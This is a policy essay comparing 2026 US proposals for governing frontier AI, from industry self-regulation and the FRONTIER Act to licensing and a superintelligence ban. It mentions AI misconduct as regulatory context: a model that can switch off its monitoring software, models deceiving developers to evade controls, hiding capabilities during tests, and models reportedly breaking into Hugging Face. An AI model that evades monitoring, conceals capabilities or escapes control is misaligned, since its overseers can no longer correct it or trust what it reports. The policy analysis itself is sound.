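Gadinis thinks the companies have already built most of what such a system needs. They publish safety frameworks and release each model with a system card, a document that describes its limits and failures. Microsoft has handled more than 1,900 cases in its internal review of sensitive AI uses since 2019, and it once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But the companies cannot provide independent proof that they followed their own procedures. California has begun registering outside verifiers, but Gadinis asks what standard they are supposed to check against.

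Accountants formed an international standards committee in London in 1973. The profession ran it for about 25 years, then the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the committee became a board of full-time members who had to give up their ties to accounting firms, and a foundation they did not control paid their salaries. In 2009 a group of securities regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over who joined the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards, and no single country's president could take control of it.

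The SEC could reform the club because companies wanted access to American investors. Governments then gave the standards force by requiring companies to use them. An AI standards board would need backing from someone with similar leverage, perhaps state governments, foreign regulators, insurers or large customers. If a federal agency had to compel the labs to comply, Gadinis's proposal would again depend on an official whom the president could fire.

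Auditors could also verify less than accountants can. They could confirm that a lab ran its tests and kept honest records, but not that a model that passed those tests was safe. Gadinis expects law to grow out of company practice, and he cites the EU's AI Act, which he says copied the firms' arrangements "almost intact". Hadfield instead traces the original 2021 bill to ordinary product-safety law. If she is right, the AI Act is weaker evidence than Gadinis suggests that labs can be left to draft the first version of the rules.

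### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would have several private regulators compete. They call this a regulatory market, and it works in four steps:

- The government sets the result it wants. For example, a model must not raise the risk that a terrorist develops a bioweapon above the risk from existing tools.
- It licenses private organisations, either companies or non-profits, to act as regulators. Each one works out the tests and technical rules that it thinks will achieve the result.
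- Every lab has to hire one of them and stay in good standing with it.
- The government checks the regulators' results, and suspends or revokes the licence of any that fall short.

Competition between private regulators is meant to encourage invention. Hadfield argues that working out how to test frontier models properly will take more money and talent than governments are likely to provide. A private regulator could raise money from investors and profit from a better or cheaper test. Having several regulators also makes the government's threat to revoke a licence believable, because labs could move to another regulator. FINRA has no rival, and some scholars think it has become so much like a government agency that it has lost the benefits of a private regulator.

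Labs might hire the most lenient regulator. Hadfield accepts that regulators would want to please their customers, and she counts the resulting pressure for cheaper, less burdensome rules as a benefit. Her safeguard is that a regulator's market share "drops to zero" if the government finds it has failed. She thinks capture would probably be no more likely than with public regulators, who are lobbied, have small budgets and may hope for jobs in industry.

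Her reply is convincing where officials can count failures. For example, they can compare the crash rate of self-driving cars with that of human drivers, then act against a regulator whose clients' cars crash too often. They cannot do this for engineered pandemics, because waiting for the first one would defeat the purpose of regulation. For the worst risks, officials would have to judge the private regulators' tests, which requires much of the expertise that governments lack. The market would also be tiny, and a regulator with only one or two frontier labs as clients might find it very hard to fail one.

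### Objections and replies

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy raise five questions about the FINRA plan. They think a body of this kind could work and want its designers to settle the questions at the start. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi advised NIST on AI.

The first concern is independence. An examiner may go easy on the companies that pay her, as critics say credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's record gives this concern some support. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, has said that some larger brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but labelled none in the first year. Kahn reports that the consultancy SLCG found at least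 13 that it thought deserved the label.

To limit industry influence, FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber its industry ones. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue that public members can acquire conflicts of interest too. They would fund the writing of safety standards entirely from outside the industry and let labs pay for shared testing tools. Although someone still has to find the outside money, this is a good answer because a lab that pays for tools has less influence than one that pays the people who decide what counts as a pass.

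National security is a harder problem because AI testers, unlike FINRA's examiners, might produce military secrets, such as a new way to attack a power grid. A body with early access to every lab's models would also be a prime target for spies. Hassabis proposes bringing federal agencies and national laboratories into the most sensitive tests. The private body could then receive a verdict without the details. But if agencies took over too much of the work, the body would become an extension of the intelligence services without their legal safeguards.

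The body would also need to be seen as legitimate. Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may not accept the judgement of an organisation that American companies pay for, and the American public may distrust one that ignores jobs and privacy. Supporters can point to the accounting board, which gained acceptance in most of the world after it cut its ties to the profession. Strict American tests could also become a global standard in practice, much as many countries rely on US drug approvals. But Kahn notes that a government could still build a dangerous model for its own military without selling it in America.

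The FINRA model looks strongest on access and talent. Labs currently let outsiders in at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. Compulsory membership could require labs to give access, as it requires brokers to hand over records. Mark would also have labs lend safety researchers to the committees that write the audit rules. The body would gain their expertise, but many of its rules would come from people who planned to return to the companies they were regulating.

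The last question, measurement, would be difficult for any regulator. Models become too capable for existing benchmarks, test results often lack a stated margin of error, and a developer can make a certificate worthless by changing the model. Hassabis's quarterly updates would help, but under the procedure FINRA follows, the SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a new rule. The supervising agency would therefore have to approve general principles and let the body change individual tests without seeking approval each time.

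Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, distrusts the labs' part in the arrangement. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he is concerned with making labs take decisions in the public interest. The best reply is that supervised self-regulation already includes more than the industry's own judgement, because Congress can write public duties into the body's charter and an agency can reject the body's rules. Wheeler's objection would still stand if that agency were a weak supervisor.

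Timothy Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Mark answers this kind of worry by pointing out that technology companies already shape policy through private lobbying. An industry body would at least give government and outsiders a formal place in a public process. He goes too far in saying that it would replace the lobbying, because a lab could still do both.

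### Why antitrust law matters

If the danger became serious enough, Hassabis's industry body could coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". A competition lawyer might see this as an agreement among rivals to hold back their products. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and concern for safety is a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous construction, but the Court refused to weigh that argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

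Much of what labs might do together carries little antitrust risk. They can usually share a method for testing models' biological knowledge or warn one another about a security flaw, since neither leads any lab to build less. Winter and Bullock ask competition authorities to confirm this, which would reassure cautious lawyers. The legal risk grows when labs agree on how fast to train models, when to release them, or whom to exclude.

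Companies can use safety standards to keep rivals out. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed the annual meeting of a private fire-safety association with new members, who voted down a proposal to allow plastic conduit. A plastic manufacturer sued one of the steel companies and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 1988. Open-weight developers might bring a similar case if closed labs wrote tests that no downloadable model could pass.

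Supervision by an agency can protect an industry body from antitrust liability. In 1963 the New York Stock Exchange lost an antitrust case after it made its members cut their wire links to two Texas dealers without giving the dealers a hearing. No agency had the power to review that decision. Twelve years later the Supreme Court let exchanges fix brokers' commissions, normally a plain antitrust violation, because Congress had given the SEC authority over the rates and the SEC had actively used it.

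An AI industry body would be safest from antitrust suits if Congress authorised it to coordinate a slowdown and a federal agency reviewed each decision. An executive order would offer much less protection. The Justice Department could promise not to sue, but state attorneys general and private companies can bring antitrust cases too. A start-up that lost its business because of the slowdown could sue the labs that had agreed to it and ask for three times its losses.

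## The case for binding federal law with powers to inspect and correct

Congress would have to pass a law even to make every lab join an industry body. Supporters of a binding statute think Congress should go further and write the labs' safety duties itself, with inspections and corrective orders to enforce them.

### Why cooperation might not last without law

A statute would ease the competitive pressure on labs that spend longer on safety, as would an industry body with compulsory membership. If two labs each find a flaw that will take three months to fix, and the law requires both to fix it before release, neither can take the other's customers by shipping early.

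Anthropic has adopted some delays on its own. It waits 14 days before using a new model to improve the next, and according to Parekh, it is delaying pretraining, the first stage of training, on its next model by at least six weeks. That is a real sacrifice for a company with public shareholders. Amodei still wants the law to require a much longer wait from everyone.

The law also has to penalize developers that refuse to comply, which Trump's June order does not do. A White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), but the September accord in which labs agreed to such auditors came with no announced penalty.

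A legal duty could also help people inside a lab who want to be open with officials. An engineer with an embarrassing test result has a better argument for sharing it if the law entitles officials to see it.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The bill that spells this out in most detail is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July after criticism of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. It covers general-purpose models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A developer's duties grow with its size over the previous three years:

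- Anyone who trains such a model must publish a report on it by the day of release, including the results of any tests for catastrophic risk. They must also tell the government about serious incidents.
- A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also register with the Commerce Department, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly independent audit.
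- A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed evaluator to assess its safety work continuously.

The bill has no exemption for open-weight or foreign developers that do business in the United States, so it comes closer to binding every lab than the White House's August framework does. A fine would still have little effect on a Chinese company with no American assets.

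The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model has to contribute in a specified way, such as by helping someone make a biological or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

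The yearly auditor and the licensed evaluator have different jobs. In a restaurant, an auditor might confirm that the cooks check the fridge every hour, as the restaurant's own manual requires, while an evaluator would test whether the fridge is cold enough. For AI, the bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the evaluators and set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Each evaluator would propose its own test methods and could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. This system is similar to Hadfield's regulatory market, except that the private evaluators could only recommend fixes.

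The bill also covers internal deployment, which Trump's executive order largely leaves out. A large lab must explain in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the Under Secretary, the lab must send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from that use.

Labs would have 72 hours to report four kinds of incident: someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, a developer loses control of a model, or a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four require no harm. It also argues that the bill would let the government see a lot but act only on large events.

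A lab could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation of the reporting, audit or evaluation rules. For a lab that had just reached the top tier, with revenue of about $4.6 million a day, that would be more than a fifth of its revenue. A lab ten times as large would lose only about 2 per cent, and might decide that paying is cheaper than complying, as some big brokerages reportedly do with FINRA's fines.

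### Trahan's revisions

On November 19 Trahan announced a revised version with five main changes, and most of them deal with weaknesses in the July text.

The July bill lets a lab choose its own evaluator, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. Under the revision, the government would assign evaluators and guarantee their access. The July bill already entitles them to a lab's unredacted records, staff and systems, but the lab can impose "reasonable security protocols". An evaluator who thinks these protocols go too far must describe the limits in its report and can refer a violation to prosecutors.

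Labs would have to report near misses as well as incidents, as airlines do. This suits a field where the first full accident could be very bad. Trahan has said Congress needs to act "before the next major incident", according to Capitol Releases. Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the bill, wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, August 2026).

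The revision also creates an Office of AI Security, whereas the July text creates an Under Secretary but no office for that person to run.

The most important change is the power to issue corrective orders. Under the July text, the government can stop a model in an emergency, but otherwise it cannot order a lab to carry out an evaluator's recommendation.

*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), raised a further complaint about the July bill, that whistleblowers had no way to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public report a serious incident in confidence. But an employee might know that the lab had broken a rule before any incident occurred, and the bill doesn't protect that employee's job.

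### A weakness in an unreleased model

Suppose a lab in the top tier already uses a new, unreleased model to write code. During a test, the evaluator finds that the model can switch off the software that monitors it. Nobody has been harmed.

The evaluator must report to the lab and the Under Secretary at the same time. If its last report said the lab's safeguards were adequate, it must send a new one within seven days of deciding that they no longer are. If it has not yet reported on the lab, the July text sets no special deadline, and a finding that the safeguards are inadequate could wait up to six months for the first regular report. The Under Secretary can demand a report sooner, but would need some reason to ask.

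State attorneys general who have signed up to receive these reports would see them too. The public might not, because the July text doesn't require labs to publish redacted copies of the extra reports, as they must for regular ones.

The lab probably wouldn't have to file an incident report, because the bill excludes deception that testers set out to provoke. The near-miss rule might still require one, depending on how it defines a near miss.

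The lab then has seven days to tell the evaluator how it plans to respond. The evaluator has another seven days to give a signed opinion on the plan, and the lab must send the plan and the opinion to the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving the report. The lab can dispute the finding in its response but has no formal right to appeal.

Under the July bill, the lab could promise to fix the monitor next year and release the model even if the evaluator called that inadequate. The US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could seek a fine and an injunction if the release broke the lab's own safety framework, but they might have no case if the framework permitted it.

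With Trahan's revision, the government could order the lab to repair the monitor. The July text has no procedure for such an order, so it leaves open what evidence officials would need and whether the lab could keep using the model or release it during the repair. It also has no special route for appeals, but ordinary administrative law would normally let the lab sue once the order was final and ask a judge to suspend it.

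If the evaluator decides that the flaw poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, without warning if there is no time to give one. Unless the Secretary's order provides otherwise, it also covers modified copies, so the lab can't avoid it by fine-tuning the model.

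Here the July text sets out the lab's rights in detail:

- The lab has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
- This provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. Until the Secretary replaces it with a final order, the lab can go to court only with a constitutional claim.
- A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on new findings. The lab can challenge it before a federal court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

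A lab could therefore lose about six weeks before a judge considered whether the evidence justified the order. Anyone who disobeys faces fines of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if they disobey deliberately.

Lawyers would probably disagree about the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires only the risk to be present or impending, so it could cover a danger that exists today even if the disaster is years away. A lab would argue that Congress meant a disaster about to happen. Under that reading, a model that could switch off its monitor but had shown no sign of doing harm might never qualify.

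The Secretary can also do nothing about an evaluator's referral, because the July text sets no deadline for answering and does not require the Secretary to explain a refusal.

### The other drafts

Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day Trahan announced her changes. The bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, and would create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy stressed clear rules for companies and room for states to add their own. Targeted News Service carried the announcement of a full discussion draft on December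 2.

Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act and Trahan's revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike the July bill, neither would displace stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider the FRONTIER Act less prescriptive than the SAFE AI Act.

The Senate's leading draft starts from a more general obligation, which lawyers call a duty of care. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would make developers design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the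 decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how strong this power should be or who would run the safety tests, but Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on them.

A law could contain both a duty of care and reporting and evaluation requirements like those in the FRONTIER Act. The duty covers dangers that nobody thought to list in a statute, but it mostly takes effect through lawsuits after something has gone wrong, whereas the reports and evaluations come beforehand.

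| Proposal | Main duties | Power over a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports; licensed evaluators for the largest labs | Emergency orders | Full text; sent to two House committees on July 23 |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Adds near-miss reports; government assigns the evaluators | Corrective orders; power to block dangerous models | Announced November 19 |
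| SAFE AI Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks | Emergency power to stop a model | Discussion draft released December 2 |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks | Power to block a release, subject to court challenge | No published text as of mid-September |

None of these had become law by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the July bill after it went to committee, although Subramanyam had pushed for a committee vote in September. Cruz cancelled a Senate committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

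Democrats take control of Congress in January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed by then. Trahan, Beyer and Jacobs will be in the majority, and Thune and Cruz will no longer set the Senate's agenda. But Trump, who said in September that AI needs no guardrail except a strong president, can veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so sponsors will still need Republicans such as Maloy and Obernolte.

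### What the labs have asked for

The largest labs say they want a federal law. OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on June 2, the same day as Trump's executive order. The paper calls for tests for severe risks, safety reports that outsiders can compare, third-party audits, and conditions on what the government may buy. Google has also published a blueprint, according to ARI (2026).

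Anthropic drafted a bill and pitched it privately to members of Congress. Politico obtained the draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic confirmed that it wrote the draft and called the proposals "sensible policies".

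Any emergency power needs some threshold. Obernolte and Trahan's bill used the same figures as the draft three months earlier, and Politico traced Anthropic's wording to California's existing AI laws. This weakens the critics' complaint, reported in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), that the draft let technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. A better criticism is that a government with only an emergency power can do nothing about a model that might kill 30 people, or about a serious flaw that isn't yet urgent. Corrective orders would let it address the flaw, and could let it address the model too if Congress didn't tie them to the same death toll.

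The labs' support for a law is therefore weak evidence of whether they would accept Trahan's version. Anthropic's draft and the July bill treat emergencies similarly, but an official who could order routine repairs would have much more influence over a lab's daily work. In one respect, though, Amodei has asked for more than the July bill would impose. The 60-to-90-day wait he proposed in November would apply to every new frontier model, whether or not anyone had found a danger.

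### Who pays, who decides and who can do the work

The sponsors respond to concerns about cost by saying that most companies would pay nothing. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues in a statement that tying coverage to large AI spending spares smaller companies "unnecessary federal red tape". Obernolte told Ripon Advance (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*) that the bill concentrates on the largest developers and the most advanced models. A lab that has spent $10 billion on AI development can afford an evaluator, but a delayed release would be a greater burden.

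But the same thresholds could let a dangerous model through. The July text allows the Under Secretary to raise them but not to lower them, so Congress would have to amend the law to cover powerful models that developers trained cheaply, as DeepSeek did.

Companies can also complain that the central standard is vague. Two evaluators working independently are unlikely to agree on the probability that a model will help start a pandemic, let alone on how to weigh that risk against the diseases the model might help cure. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the bill's flexibility, since it licenses evaluators to judge each lab's framework "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law". That keeps the law from going out of date, but it leaves the hardest decisions to the evaluators and the official who approves their methods, so a lab would not know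 what the law required until they had decided.

People on both sides worry about political control. The president can fire the Secretary of Commerce at will, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress probably couldn't give the power to an independent regulator instead. The July bill requires the Secretary to consult the Under Secretary before issuing an emergency order, but the Secretary can ignore the advice.

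The sponsors reply that the Secretary has to follow a set procedure, which includes giving written reasons for a final order, defending it in court, and sending Congress a copy within three days. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the emergency section would also be the "exclusive means" for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria", and a lab in that position would benefit a good deal from a defined process and review by a judge. Officials could still try to avoid the process by giving another reason for a restriction, such as export policy.

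These checks are better at restraining a hostile Secretary than at getting a passive one to act. Participating state attorneys general could sue a lab that hid an incident or refused access to its evaluator, even if the federal government ignored the violation. They could not issue or enforce an emergency order.

The government may also lack the staff to use its powers well. A House committee advanced Obernolte's separate bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary consult expert panels, and evaluators could subcontract specialised work.

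Private evaluators may be scarce too. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argues that there is no private market for independent safety checks yet, so the government will have to do the checking at first. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly said that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint rely on test methods that do not exist. But Nat Purser of AVERI, an auditing institute, praised the July bill's "strong auditing provisions", according to Capitol Releases.

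The July bill avoids forcing labs to hire evaluators who aren't ready. A very large lab doesn't have to hire one until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first evaluator with room for a client. But the bill sets no deadline for licensing one. If no applicant qualified, the law's closest form of inspection would never begin.

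## The case for licences, pauses and prohibition

Supporters of licensing would reverse the FRONTIER Act's default, which lets labs carry on while no evaluator is available. A lab could not train a proposed model if nobody were qualified to judge it.

Supporters of these measures argue that whoever wants to build a dangerous product should have to show that it is safe. Drug companies already have to do this before selling a new medicine, because they chose to make it, stand to profit from it and know most about it. The same is true of labs and their models. Supporters want labs to make their case before training, since a finished model can do damage inside the company before it is released. No lab could make that case today for a system far more capable than current ones, if UK AISI is right about the limits of current safety techniques.

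On this view, a lab should need permission to proceed even if it cooperates with regulators. A lab that shares every test result with officials still decides for itself whether the results are good enough, and it can be wrong even when it is honest. The public would bear much of the harm but has no say in the decision.

In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders notes that in 2025 Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely. The office says neither company has done anything meaningful to back this up. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks after that statement, which partly answers the criticism, though withholding one model is a much smaller step than halting development.

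Requiring proof of safety can also delay the benefits of AI. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), said in a statement (ITIF, 2026) that better AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. If no lab can meet the burden of proof, a licensing law is a ban until the science improves, and some patients will die waiting for treatments that AI would have found. Supporters of the requirement reply that a delay only postpones most of the benefits, whereas a loss of control could be permanent. That is a good reason to demand proof for superintelligence, but a weaker one for models like today's, because people have been able to repair most of the damage those models have done.

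### How a licence would work

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, uses the term "AI Oversight" for a complete licensing system. The US government would track and license both the hardware for making frontier models and the creation of those models, and it would license their dissemination. A lab that trained a model in secret would still need chips, so the hardware rules might expose it. The dissemination rules would apply when a lab wanted to sell its model or let anyone download it.

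ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* gives more of the detail. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, proposes three licences:

- A developer needs a training licence for any model that will take more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train. It has to submit a detailed plan for reducing the risks, including how it would shut the system down if they became unacceptable.
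- A cloud provider or data centre needs a compute licence if it can perform more than 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. It has to track its hardware and check who its customers are, as banks do.
- A company that builds on a licensed model needs an application licence. Approval is automatic unless the company makes the model significantly more capable.

The compute licence would cover much smaller facilities than the training licence suggests. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, and at that speed they would need more than three years to reach 10<sup>25</sup>. ControlAI doesn't explain the choice, but a low threshold makes it harder for a developer to hide a training run by spreading it over many small sites. But it would also require universities and ordinary cloud companies to keep records about work that endangers nobody.

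Computing power is a convenient trigger for regulation because a lab can estimate it before training starts and the cloud provider can confirm it. A lab can't measure a model's capability until it has trained at least part of the model. Intended use works well as a trigger for a medical device, which has one purpose, but the same general-purpose model can be used to write poems or to attack a bank.

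A risk plan is much less than proof of safety. ControlAI asks for something closer to proof in a separate rule, which would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a system without a safety case, a robust argument that the system won't use its dangerous capabilities. The regulator would have to judge whether the argument was sound and, if it applied the rule strictly, refuse any system for which no one could make a sound argument using current science.

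ControlAI proposes turning national bodies such as UK AISI and CAISI into independent regulators. A safety board would set the thresholds and could order a lab to shut down a model. If a developer broke a regulator's prohibition, officials could withdraw its licences, delete its AI systems and prosecute it.

The proposal sets no deadline for deciding on an application and describes no appeal. A licensing law would need at least the hearing and court review that the FRONTIER Act provides, because officials can lift a suspension but can't restore a model once they have deleted every copy. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a US regulator would probably have to answer to the president.

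Existing American law doesn't allow a full licensing system, according to a memo LawAI wrote while President Biden's executive order on AI was in force. The memo reviewed powers ranging from export controls to wartime production law. Export controls come fairly close, but they generally don't cover software that anyone may download and share, so regulators could not use them to require a licence for releasing an open-weight model.

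### Pausing until the rules exist

A licensing agency could take years to build, and labs might train the most dangerous models in the meantime. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would avoid this by stopping work first. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

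The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence. It would also pause development of any system trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

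Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face what Sanders's office calls the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forcing it to dissolve.

The pause ends when the department is ready, so labs can't just wait for a set date to arrive. This also lets politicians decide how long the pause lasts. A Congress that wanted no more AI could refuse to fund enough staff, and a president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and have the department approve weak rules.

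Sanders had already proposed another kind of pause in March 2026, when he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would stop companies building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. That would limit labs' future computing power but let them keep using the chips they already had.

Labs could also agree to pause. LawAI points to Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. A company sued under antitrust law for taking part could use the approval as a defence. LawAI thinks such agreements could cover a pause or a limit on how fast training runs grow. Approval would remove much of the legal risk from the slowdown that Hassabis wants an industry body to coordinate, but any lab could still decline to join.

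Some people inside the labs share the fear of superintelligence and want the government to go further. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". These few endorsements don't show how most employees at these companies view a ban.

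Some critics of the industry think the bill goes too far. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who called for an AI agency in Senate testimony in 2023, still wants one and accepts that a temporary pause might have to last for years. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) objects to a ban that is permanent and applies to only one country.

A conditional ban would meet half of his objection. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists agreed, or how public support would be measured. But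 a lab that solved the safety problem would have a way to end the ban, whereas under the Sanders bill it would have to persuade Congress to repeal the law.

### What exactly the law would forbid

A criminal law has to tell people what they may not do, and nobody has found a good way to do this for superintelligence. Legislators can define it by what the finished system can do, by the computing power used to build it, or by warning signs that appear during development.

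Sanders and Casar's main definition is a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. That is close to what people fear, but a lab can confirm it only by testing a system that already exists. By then the lab has broken the law and created the danger the law was meant to prevent. Regulators could require tests at intervals during training and make the lab stop when a model came close to the limit. This would help if capabilities grew gradually, but it would fail if they jumped between tests or if the model hid what it could do.

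A ban's reach also depends on its wording. The September 3 version of Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a "broad range" of domains, which some AI systems arguably did already. The version they introduced three weeks later set a higher threshold, though "human" could still mean an average person or the best expert in each field. Their alternative definition, a system capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, is even harder to test.

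A limit on computing power is easy to check, but it becomes a less accurate measure of a model's ability every year as researchers learn to train models more efficiently. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves each year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> in about three years and four months, and the Sanders bill's pause would no longer cover it. It would still cover a large but harmless model that generates video.

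Developers can also make a finished model more capable without another big training run. About four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, university researchers could add similar reasoning to an existing model for less than $5,000. Officials can prevent superintelligence by controlling data centres if it requires ever larger training runs, but a compute limit might not even slow it down if it depends on a new idea that needs little compute.

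Lawmakers could update the number. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, initially sets it at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Energy Secretary could propose another definition, subject to approval by Congress, according to Congress Docket's summary of the bill. But requiring Congress to approve each change brings back the delay the procedure is meant to avoid.

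The flaws of compute thresholds do less harm in a licensing system than in a ban. If a threshold wrongly catches a harmless model, a licensing system makes the developer apply before carrying on, whereas a criminal prohibition ends the project. Computing power is therefore a reasonable way to decide who must apply for a licence, as long as the regulator then looks at what the model can do. ControlAI proposes something similar, since its bans on particular capabilities would apply even to models too small to need a licence.

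Banning systems that show warning signs would let officials act earlier than banning only finished superintelligence. The Sanders bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor" traits. They include deceiving humans, modifying its own functions, helping to design a biological weapon and being able "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points out that the sponsors said today's models can automate research and hack into computers. If they are right, the bill would outlaw models that people already use.

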